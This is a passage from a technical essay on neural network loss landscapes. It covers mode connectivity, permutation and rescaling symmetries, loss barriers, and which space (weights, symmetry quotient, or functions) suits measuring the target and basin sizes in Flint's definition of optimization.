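In all of them, flatter solutions had lower error on new images. After alignment, flatter solutions were also closer together, and barriers were lowest between two flat solutions, higher between a flat and a sharp one, and highest between two sharp ones. Reordering the units accounted for most of the reduction in barriers, while normalisation mainly changed distances and the shape of the error curve along the path.

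VGG16 didn't have these low barriers. Its training error rose to around 20% along the direct path, even between flat solutions. But when Pittorino and colleagues trained the midpoint for another 300 passes through the data and routed the path through the trained network, the error stayed below 0.1%. A high barrier on the direct path therefore doesn't mean that two solutions lie in separate pieces of the low-loss set.

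The experiments also included binary networks, whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Each path between two solutions changed one weight at a time. In networks with one hidden layer trained on synthetic data, the barriers disappeared as the number of weights grew, and alignment made little difference. In deeper binary networks, alignment lowered the barriers, but they often remained large.

The barriers in this study may be higher than necessary, because the alignment makes only one pass through the layers and ignores the biases. Each comparison also used only five pairs of networks. The ranking of flat and sharp solutions is more reliable than any individual barrier, since it appeared across several architectures and datasets.

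### The conjecture of a single region

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that, if a network is wide enough, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches of data) belong to a set of networks whose hidden units can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them.

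The conjecture leaves out rescaling because gradient descent tends to balance the weights, so it favours some scales over others. The lengths of Pal and Rai's retrained networks barely varied, which supports this choice.

For networks with one hidden layer, Entezari and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for random starting weights. Some permutation makes the output of any network on the line between the two networks nearly equal to the corresponding weighted average of their outputs. With d inputs and h hidden units, the difference is at most of order h^(−1/(2d+4)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 256 times as many hidden units with two inputs and 2^1572 times as many with 784, so the bound is too loose to be informative for image classifiers of realistic size. The theorem also holds when the two networks compute completely different functions, as random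 networks usually do.

Their main evidence is a comparison between two groups of networks. They trained the networks in the first group separately, and made the second group by shuffling the units of a single trained network, so its members were known to be copies of each other. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers in the two groups were similar and changed in the same way with width and depth.

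Ainsworth and colleagues object that this result could hold even if the separately trained networks can't be connected. Most of the comparison uses barriers measured before the networks are aligned, and these could be equally high whether the networks are copies or different solutions.

Entezari and colleagues searched for permutations that would remove the barriers. Trying every ordering was feasible only up to 16 hidden units, which have about 2 × 10^13 orderings. For larger networks they used simulated annealing, a random search that gradually settles on good candidates. It reduced the barriers for shallow networks on easy datasets but failed on VGG and ResNet models. It also failed on the known copies of those models, so the first failure is no evidence against the conjecture.

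### Tests with better matching

*Git Re-Basin* provided stronger evidence by constructing the permutations directly. Ainsworth and colleagues tried matching units by their weights, matching them by their activations on the training data, and a slower search for a permutation that gives low loss at the midpoint between the two networks. The search gave the lowest loss barriers, but weight matching came close and took seconds.

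All three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 units trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, weight matching also removed it between sufficiently wide ResNet-20s, but a barrier remained at the standard width. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the largest reduction in the barrier was 67%.

They list several other failures:

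- networks in the early stages of training
- VGG networks trained on handwritten digits
- fully connected digit networks trained with unsuitable learning rates
- ConvNeXt image classifiers, whose design leaves few units that can be reordered

A remaining barrier could mean that no permutation works or that the algorithm missed a good one. Ainsworth and colleagues note that the number of permutations makes the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

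Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that barriers also arise because averaging two aligned networks reduces the variance of their units' activations. Units paired by alignment typically had a correlation of only about 0.4 across inputs. The average of two equally variable signals with correlation r has (1 + r)/2 times their variance, so a typical first-layer unit at the midpoint has about 70% of the original variance. If the same loss occurred at every layer, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. In real networks, activations in later layers of the midpoint network became nearly constant, so it could barely distinguish between inputs.

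A correction called REPAIR rescales and shifts the signals in the midpoint network until their mean and spread match those of the original networks. The table shows the midpoint network's accuracy on test images.

| Network | Images | Aligned only | Aligned and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
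| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, layer normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | under 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | under 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | ImageNet | under 1% | 64.2% |

For comparison, the original ResNet-18s had 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the corrected ResNet-50 was still 20 percentage points less accurate than its originals, and the wider version was 13 points less accurate.

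The difference between the two ResNet-20 rows accounts for the disagreement between earlier studies. Layer normalisation partly corrects the loss of variance because it standardises the signals for each input, whereas batch normalisation doesn't correct it because it uses fixed averages from training. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation in their CIFAR-10 networks, while earlier researchers who found large barriers had not.

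The correction moves the midpoint network off the line between the original networks, so the high accuracies in the last column don't show that the line itself stays in the low-loss set. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that some correction of this kind appears necessary at practical widths, at least without layer normalisation.

Other studies also limit the conjecture. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks even after permutation, and suggests that high learning rates lead to genuinely diverse solutions. Greater width doesn't always lower the barrier, either. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed network. As the learner's width grew, the barrier after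 permutation fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

### Convex or star-shaped

Low barriers between pairs of networks don't imply that all the solutions form a single convex region. If we reorder networks B and C to match network A, there may still be a barrier between B and C, and removing it may require a permutation that creates a barrier between one of them and A.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) concludes that existing evidence supports only connections between pairs of networks, where each pair can use its own permutation. The stronger claim, that one permutation per network connects it to all the others at once, remains open. The first evidence for it is that barriers among three networks fall as the networks get wider. A single permutation can also align two networks throughout training, so each unit in one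 network seems to keep matching the same unit in the other.

For easy tasks, more than three networks can share an alignment. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned five digit classifiers with one another and averaged their weights. The averaged network classified 99.5% of the training images correctly, compared with 100% for each original. Its training loss was 0.014, while the originals' losses were zero to four decimal places, so the loss threshold determines whether the averaged network counts as part of the low-loss set.

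The low-loss region could also be star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from a central solution to any other solution crosses no loss barrier, but lines between some of the outer solutions do. Pittorino and colleagues found a lower barrier between a flat and a sharp solution than between two sharp ones, which fits a star shape better than a convex one. They suggest that dense regions of flat solutions lie at the centre, with sharper solutions branching out like the arms of an octopus.

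If they are right, the volume that Scherlis and Belrose's method can measure depends on which network it starts from. Straight lines from a network at the centre could reach into all the arms, while lines from the end of one arm would miss most of the others. But the method limits changes in behaviour rather than loss, so even lines from the centre would reach only the parts of the arms where behaviour stays similar.

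### Continuous symmetries and transformers

Copies that differ only in scale can have an arbitrarily high loss barrier between them. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the solutions (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both compute f(x) = x. At their midpoint, (5.05, 5.05), ab is 25.5 and the loss is about 600. Permuting hidden units can't remove this barrier, because the network has only one.

Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, proved that the barrier between rescaled copies can also be arbitrarily high in deep networks if the activation function before the last layer allows rescaling. This holds even after the best reordering of the last hidden layer, but their proof doesn't cover permutations of the other layers. If the weights have an upper limit, the barrier does too. They suggest that barriers are often low in practice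 because gradient descent reaches only a small part of the solution set.

If a curve of solutions with curvature at most κ joins two networks a distance d apart, and κd is small, the straight line between the networks stays within about κd²/8 of the solution set. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are 1.12 apart and the curvature of the solution curve between them is at most 0.71, which gives a bound of about 0.11. The midpoint of the line is about 0.08 from the curve.

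For networks without activation functions, Zhao and colleagues counted the connected pieces of the solution set exactly. If the network has l square weight matrices, there are as many independent training examples as inputs, and the targets are also independent, the set has 2^(l−1) pieces. Two matrices therefore give two pieces, whether the hidden layer has 2 units or 512. The 512 units can be ordered in about 10^1166 ways, but treating reordered networks as the same reduces the number of pieces only from two to one, because continuous symmetries already connect many of the reordered copies.

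In transformers, an attention head's query and key matrices have a continuous symmetry like the one between its value and output matrices. The product of the query and key matrices determines how strongly one position in a text draws on another. Zhao, Walters and Yu's survey describes this symmetry for the standard design. For example, if a head has only one query weight and one key weight, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same attention scores, but their midpoint (0, 0) gives all positions equal attention.

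Matching individual units is therefore not enough to align attention heads. One could instead compare the product of each head's query and key matrices, which is the same for all these copies, but one would still have to pair the heads.

All the barrier tests above used image classifiers, and language models may vary more. Juneja and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that language models without a low-loss line between them generalise in different ways.

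### What a zero barrier leaves open

Linearly connected networks can compute different functions. Suppose we train f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example, the input (1, 1) with label 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit it exactly, as does every point on the line between them. But on the input (1, 0), the first solution outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The model has no hidden units to permute or rescale, so neither solution is a copy of the other.

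The five digit classifiers that Ainsworth and colleagues averaged all fit their training data perfectly, but their losses on test images ranged from 0.111 to 0.153. Exact copies would have had identical test losses. The averaged network had a test loss of 0.073, lower than any of the five, though its accuracy was slightly lower.

Differences between two networks are easier to see when they were trained on different data. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 so that one network saw mostly images from the first 50 classes and the other mostly from the last 50. After alignment, some networks on the line between them had a lower loss on the full test set than either original. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with their correction and report that each original was more accurate on the classes it had seen more often. The originals therefore computed different functions, even though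 the networks between them worked well.

None of these figures measures how often two aligned networks disagree on individual inputs. Accuracy gives only a range, since two classifiers with 94% accuracy might make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on up to 12% of images. Counting the disagreements takes one run of each network over the test set, so there is little reason to report a barrier without that count.

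In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) looked for different functions among networks that fit the training data equally well. They used ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. For each fixed set of hidden weights, they could calculate exactly what the training data imply about the output weights, and therefore about the prediction for a new input.

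They started from one good set of hidden-layer outputs on the training data and changed the hidden weights in three ways that would not affect the fit:

- They rotated the hidden-layer outputs without making any of them negative, which preserves the relationships between training examples.
- Where a unit's output was zero, they varied the negative number going into its ReLU.
- They changed the weights in directions that none of the training inputs could detect, which exist when there are more inputs than examples.

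Ten versions of each change gave 1,000 combinations. All of them had the same training error by construction, but their predictions for some new inputs formed several clusters. Permutation and rescaling can't explain these differences in predictions.

The networks in this experiment didn't come from gradient descent, and the training inputs were random numbers, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces such different solutions. Fisher and Marzouk also discuss a related experiment with 200,000 random settings of the hidden weights, and warn that a continuous range of weights might fill the gaps between clusters. Those weights would add more functions that fit the data, but they wouldn't make the existing functions equivalent.

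A zero barrier also doesn't measure volume. If one convex region is half as wide as another in every direction, the straight line between any two points in either region still stays inside that region. For the clothing network, the two volumes would differ by a factor of 2^669,706. That is 669,706 bits, about 86 times as many as all its permuted copies contribute. In *Position*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) similarly argue that, for generating new networks, knowing that paths connect good solutions doesn't tell us how those solutions are distributed or how to sample the ones we want.

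## Deciding whether target smallness belongs in the quotient

Flint's definition requires a target set that is small relative to the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the system reaches the target. Flint gave no way to measure the two sets and no threshold for "small". One commenter asked whether a target would still qualify if it contained all but one configuration in the space, and suggested comparing the measures of the two sets. For a neural network, the result can depend on whether the configurations are weight vectors, orbits or functions.

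### Dummy variables and physical states

Another commenter described how to make any system look like a powerful optimizer by adding variables that do nothing except reset to zero after each step. Each added variable enlarges the basin, because it can start at any value, but leaves the target, where all of them are zero, the same size. Adding 1,000 such 32-bit variables to a training program makes the target 2^32,000 times smaller relative to the basin. This adds 32,000 bits of apparent optimization, about four times the 7,750 bits from the clothing network's permuted copies, without making the network any better at recognising clothes.

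The trick works only because the target requires the dummy variables to be zero. If the target is every configuration with low loss, the dummy variables can take any value in both the target and the basin, so they enlarge both by the same factor. The pushforward identity has the same condition, that the set must consist of whole equivalence classes. The commenter suggested choosing the configuration space by Occam's razor, but doubted that this would settle the matter, since observers differ in what they find simple.

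Flint's own position leaves less choice. The essay treats configurations as physical states of the whole computer, so that the analysis covers a complete system rather than an inert part changed from outside. On this view, two networks that differ only in the order of their units are different configurations, because they store the same values in different memory cells.

Counting physical states doesn't settle the question of size either, because we still have to choose which variables to count. Another objection to the definition was that entropy never falls in a closed system, so the target can't be smaller than the basin. A computer can bring its weights into a small set only by giving off heat, and the target is small only if we leave that heat out of the description.

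### The case for each space

The argument for weight space is that training happens there. The software draws starting weights, each step changes weights, and a perturbation of the kind Flint describes overwrites weights. The result of training also depends on which copy of a network it starts from. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) point out that extreme rescalings of the starting weights can make the trained network arbitrarily bad, a result they credit to Neyshabur and colleagues. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a technique called teleportation, which exploits the differences between equivalent weight vectors by moving the weights along a set of equal loss to a point with a different gradient.

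The argument for the symmetry quotient is that copies differ only in labelling, so they shouldn't count as separate solutions. The hidden units of the clothing network can be ordered in about 10^2333 ways. Dong and Cheng argue that the quotient is the natural state space for shallow networks. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that programs that generate network weights waste capacity on redundant degrees of freedom if they ignore symmetry.

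Function space seems the best place to measure the target's size if the aim is to predict what a trained network will do. Two networks that give the same output on every input are equally useful and equally dangerous, whether or not a symmetry connects them. Working in function space also treats as one the equivalent networks that permutation and rescaling leave separate, and it lets us compare architectures with different numbers of weights. Dong and Cheng call the functions that networks compute the objects of real interest, although they work with the quotient.

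None of these papers discusses Flint's definition. Their arguments concern training, geometry and the generation of weights, so applying them to target size is an extension. Only the physical-state position comes from the debate about optimization itself.

### Whether training can be described on the quotient

A simplified description of a process is self-contained if its next state depends only on its current one. For example, we can follow a pendulum's angle and speed without tracking its atoms. A quotient passes this test if two copies of a network are still copies of each other after one training step. Training then moves orbits to orbits, and we can ask which orbits lie in the basin.

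Permutation passes this test. Let P be the matrix that rearranges the entries of a weight vector when we reorder the hidden units.

1. Reordering doesn't change the loss, so L(Pw) = L(w) for every w.
2. Differentiating both sides gives Pᵀ∇L(Pw) = ∇L(w).
3. Since PPᵀ is the identity matrix, ∇L(Pw) = P∇L(w). The gradient at the reordered network is the reordered gradient.
4. One step of gradient descent from Pw therefore leads to Pw − η∇L(Pw) = P(w − η∇L(w)), the reordered version of the step from w.

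The same argument applies at every step, so two reordered copies remain reordered copies throughout training, provided they see the same batches of data. Weight decay doesn't affect this, because reordering preserves the length of the weight vector. Momentum and Adam don't either, because they apply the same rule to every entry.

The proof uses only the fact that P preserves length, so it also covers the sign flips of tanh networks. Plain gradient descent also passes the test for rotations inside an attention head, but Adam doesn't, because it adjusts each weight separately and a rotation mixes the weights.

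Rescaling fails. Let S be the diagonal matrix that multiplies each weight by its scale factor. The same differentiation gives ∇L(Sw) = S⁻¹∇L(w), so a step from Sw leads to

Sw − ηS⁻¹∇L(w) = S(w − ηS⁻²∇L(w))

Apart from the outer S, which doesn't change the function, this is a step from the original network with a different learning rate for each weight. Multiplying a weight by c has the same effect as dividing its learning rate by c².

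Take the two-weight network f(x) = abx with loss ½(ab − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1. The starting weights (a, b) = (1, 0.5) and (10, 0.05) both give f(x) = 0.5x. The table shows the product ab after each step.

| Steps taken | From (1, 0.5) | From (10, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −38.6 |
| 3 | 0.68 | −204 |

The run from (1, 0.5) approaches the correct product of 1, while the run from (10, 0.05) overshoots to 5.5 and then diverges. In terms of the original weights, the second run has a learning rate of 10 for b and 0.001 for a. If the network had a ReLU and trained on x = 1, the incoming weight a would be negative after the third step, so the unit would output zero and training would stop.

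This example is also relevant to Flint's test of robustness. If someone overwrites (1, 0.5) with (10, 0.05) partway through training, the function stays the same, but the run no longer reaches the target. Both settings are the same point in the rescaling quotient, so a description there cannot explain the failure.

Working in function space is even worse, because it treats the weight vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0) as the same point. Both compute f(x) = 0, though no rescaling connects them. The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so training that starts there never moves. Training from (1, 0) converges to ab = 1.

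### A basin that cuts across orbits

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, worked out exactly which starts converge for this loss, apart from a set of zero area. The critical learning rate, above which a run fails, is 1 for the start (1, 0.5) and about 0.04 for (10, 0.05). At a learning rate of 0.1, their condition simplifies to

a² + b² < 39.9 + 0.1ab

This region is an ellipse, and the orbits are hyperbolas that extend to infinity. Each orbit whose product lies between −19 and 21 is partly inside the ellipse and partly outside. All other orbits are completely outside.

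The basin therefore has no single size on the quotient. Suppose again that a and b are uniform between 0 and 10, so that about 32% of starting points converge. If an orbit counts as part of the basin when at least one of its members converges, the basin's pushforward measure is 54%. If every member in the square has to converge, the measure is zero, because each orbit contains a point with a = 10, which does not converge.

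One could instead give each orbit a probability of success. Among starting points with a product of 0.5, 83% converge, compared with 69% for a product of 5, 19% for 20 and none above 21. These probabilities average to the correct 32%, but they depend on how the starting distribution spreads points along each orbit, so using them brings back the information that merging removed.

The target has the same problem. At a solution, the steepest curvature of the loss is a² + b², and the solution is stable only if this is below 2/η, which is 20 here. At (1, 1) the curvature is 2, and training corrects a small perturbation. At (10, 0.1) it is about 100, and each step initially multiplies the error in the product by −9. Both points have zero loss and compute the same function, but the system returns only to (1, 1) after a perturbation.

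Near the edge of the ellipse, the outcome of training is simpler to describe in function space. Liang and Montúfar proved that an arbitrarily small change to a starting point on the edge can send training to solutions with very different weights, or to the saddle at (0, 0). The position on the orbit is therefore unpredictable there, but every solution computes the same function, f(x) = x. Adding weight decay makes the edge a fractal, so whether training converges also becomes unpredictable there.

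### What smaller steps do not fix

A smaller learning rate removes the overshoot. With a rate below about 0.02, gradient descent converges from nearly every starting point in the 10 × 10 square. We can check whether the rest of the problem disappears too by taking the limit of infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow.

Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, give an exact equation for the two-weight network. Gradient flow never changes λ = a² − b² (not the volume exponent this time). With p = ab, the loss ½(p − 1)² gives

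dp/dt = −√(λ² + 4p²) · (p − 1)

The product always moves towards 1, but its speed depends on λ. The square root is 1.25 for the run starting at (1, 0.5) and about 100 for the run starting at (10, 0.05). The second run therefore initially moves 80 times as fast through the same functions.

With more weights, training can also take rescaled copies of a network to different functions. Suppose one ReLU unit with two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = u·ReLU(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), is trained on a single example, the input (1, 0) with label 2. The second input is zero, so v₂ never changes.

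| Starting weights (u, v₁, v₂) | Output for (1, 0), before and after | Output for (0, 1), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.00, 2.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| (0.1, 10, 10) | 1.00, 2.00 | 1.00, 2.00 |

With the large outgoing weight, training fits the example by doubling v₁, which changes the network's response to the first input only. With the small outgoing weight, it doubles u, which changes the response to both inputs. The two runs start from the same function and fit the data exactly, but they end with different responses to the second input, which was absent from training.

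Dong and Cheng acknowledge that ordinary gradient flow and gradient flow on their quotient generally follow different paths in function space. Moving along an orbit doesn't change the network's outputs, but the position on the orbit determines how the next step changes them.

One could keep the quotient and add the missing information. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, for a dense set of starting weights in a ReLU network of any depth, gradient flow follows a rule that depends only on rescaling-invariant quantities and the starting point. The starting point enters through one number per hidden unit that stays constant during training, the squared length of the unit's incoming weights (with its bias) minus that of its outgoing weights. For the clothing network, this adds 1,024 numbers to a quotient of 668,682 dimensions, so the full description has 669,706 dimensions, as many as the network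 has weights and biases.

Even this can fail for the larger symmetries of networks without activation functions. In *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, Tao (2026) studied products of two matrices with a hidden layer wider than both the input and the output. If the starting weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one, no single rule in terms of the product matrix works for every loss, unless the network has one input and one output. Tao's result concerns exact rules, so an approximate one might still be good enough in practice.

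### Solutions that training cannot reach

The conserved numbers can also prevent training from reaching any solution. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) analyses gradient flow in networks with one hidden layer, at least two inputs, a single output and, for simplicity, no biases.

Let c be the squared length of a unit's incoming weights minus the square of its outgoing weight. If c is negative, the outgoing weight cannot be zero, because its square is at least −c. Gradient flow changes weights continuously, so the outgoing weight cannot change sign either. If the solution needs a negative outgoing weight and every unit with negative c starts with a positive one, training cannot reach the solution unless some other unit's outgoing weight can change sign.

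A single unit is enough to show the effect. Let the correct function be −(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and take two rescaled copies of the same starting network:

- **Incoming weights (0.1, 0.1), outgoing weight 1.** Here c is −0.98, so the outgoing weight stays above 0.98. The output can't be negative, and the best training can do is shrink the incoming weights until the unit is silent. The mean squared error ends at 7/6.
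- **Incoming weights (1, 1), outgoing weight 0.1.** Here c is 1.99. The outgoing weight passes through zero and ends at about −0.86, the incoming weights end at about 1.17, and the error falls to zero.

Both copies start as 0.1(x₁ + x₂), so they are the same point in the quotient. But only one of them is in the basin, however small the training steps are.

If n units have negative c, the weight vectors that share the starting values of c form 2ⁿ separate pieces, one for each pattern of signs in the outgoing weights. Merging permuted copies reduces these to n + 1 kinds, because only the number of positive outgoing weights matters. For ten such units, 1,024 pieces reduce to 11 kinds. A solution may therefore be reachable with its units in a different order, but reordering them can't change how many outgoing weights are positive.

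Rescaling can remove the obstruction. Nurisso and colleagues prove that any unit with nonzero incoming and outgoing weights has exactly one rescaled copy for each value of c, so rescaling the units before training can make every c positive without changing the function. Gradient flow can't do this because it keeps c constant.

They also trained networks on a dataset of breast cancer cases, with 100 random starts for each setting. When every unit had negative c, the average test loss was 0.69, the same as always guessing 50%, whether the network had 4 hidden units or 256. When every c was positive, the average loss was 0.41 with 4 units and 0.19 with 256.

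The obstruction is probably rare in ordinary training. Under common initialisations, the chance of a unit with negative c becomes negligible when there are many inputs and hidden units. If a network with one hidden layer has several outputs, as most classifiers do, the pieces are connected. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks. Larger steps, weight decay and Adam also break the conservation law. But the result shows that a starting point can lie outside the basin even when one of its rescaled copies lies inside it.

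### What this means for the basin

Flint's comparison requires the target and the basin to be in the same space. For ordinary gradient descent, that space can be either weight space or its quotient by permutations alone. Both give the same ratio between the target's and the basin's probabilities under the starting distribution, because merging reordered copies of a network changes neither probability.

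An example from Şimşek and colleagues illustrates the permutation quotient. Their loss has two interchangeable weights and two minima, at (1, 2) and (2, 1). Gradient flow never crosses the line where the weights are equal, so the larger weight stays larger, and each minimum's basin is half the plane. Merging the copies leaves one minimum and one half-plane. Trajectories that start exactly on the line stay there and end at a saddle at about (1.44, 1.44), whether or not the copies are merged. When each unit has several weights, units rarely become identical and trajectories can pass around points where units are identical, but the basins of reordered minima are still reordered copies of each other.

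Rescaled copies can be merged if the training method ignores scale, for example by converting the network to a fixed representative before every step. If we balance the two-weight network first, (1, 0.5) and (10, 0.05) both become (0.71, 0.71), and the next product is 0.55 for both. But each choice of representative gives a different training method. With a = 10 as the representative, both copies would overshoot to 5.5. Lebeurrier and colleagues choose the scales so that training approximates gradient descent on rescaling-invariant products of weights. One of their networks, rescaled once before training, reached the usual accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data.

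If training succeeds from almost every starting point, the basin's probability is close to 1 and the choice of space matters much less. The ratio is then roughly the probability of the low-loss set. Merging doesn't change that probability unless one switches to a new measure, such as one that counts every function equally.

| Question | Space | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| How much does training narrow down its starting points? | Weight space, with or without merging permutations | Probability under the starting distribution, for both target and basin |
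| Will a run recover if its weights change? | Weight space | Probability of recovery for a stated kind of perturbation |
| How likely are random weights to solve the task already, as in the volume hypothesis? | Any of the three | Starting distribution or its pushforward |
| How many different solutions are there, apart from relabelling? | Quotient by permutation and rescaling | Number of separate pieces at a stated loss threshold |
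| How narrow is the range of behaviour after training? | Function space | Covering number, with a stated tolerance and set of inputs |

Suppose the target for the two-weight network is the set where |ab − 1| ≤ 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.01, the basin covers almost the whole square, and the target makes up 9.2 parts in 10,000 of the basin. At a learning rate of 0.1, the basin covers only 32% of the square and contains about 80% of the target, so the fraction of the basin that lies in the target rises to 23 parts in 10,000. Raising the learning rate therefore makes this fraction two and a half times larger, even though the target is the same.
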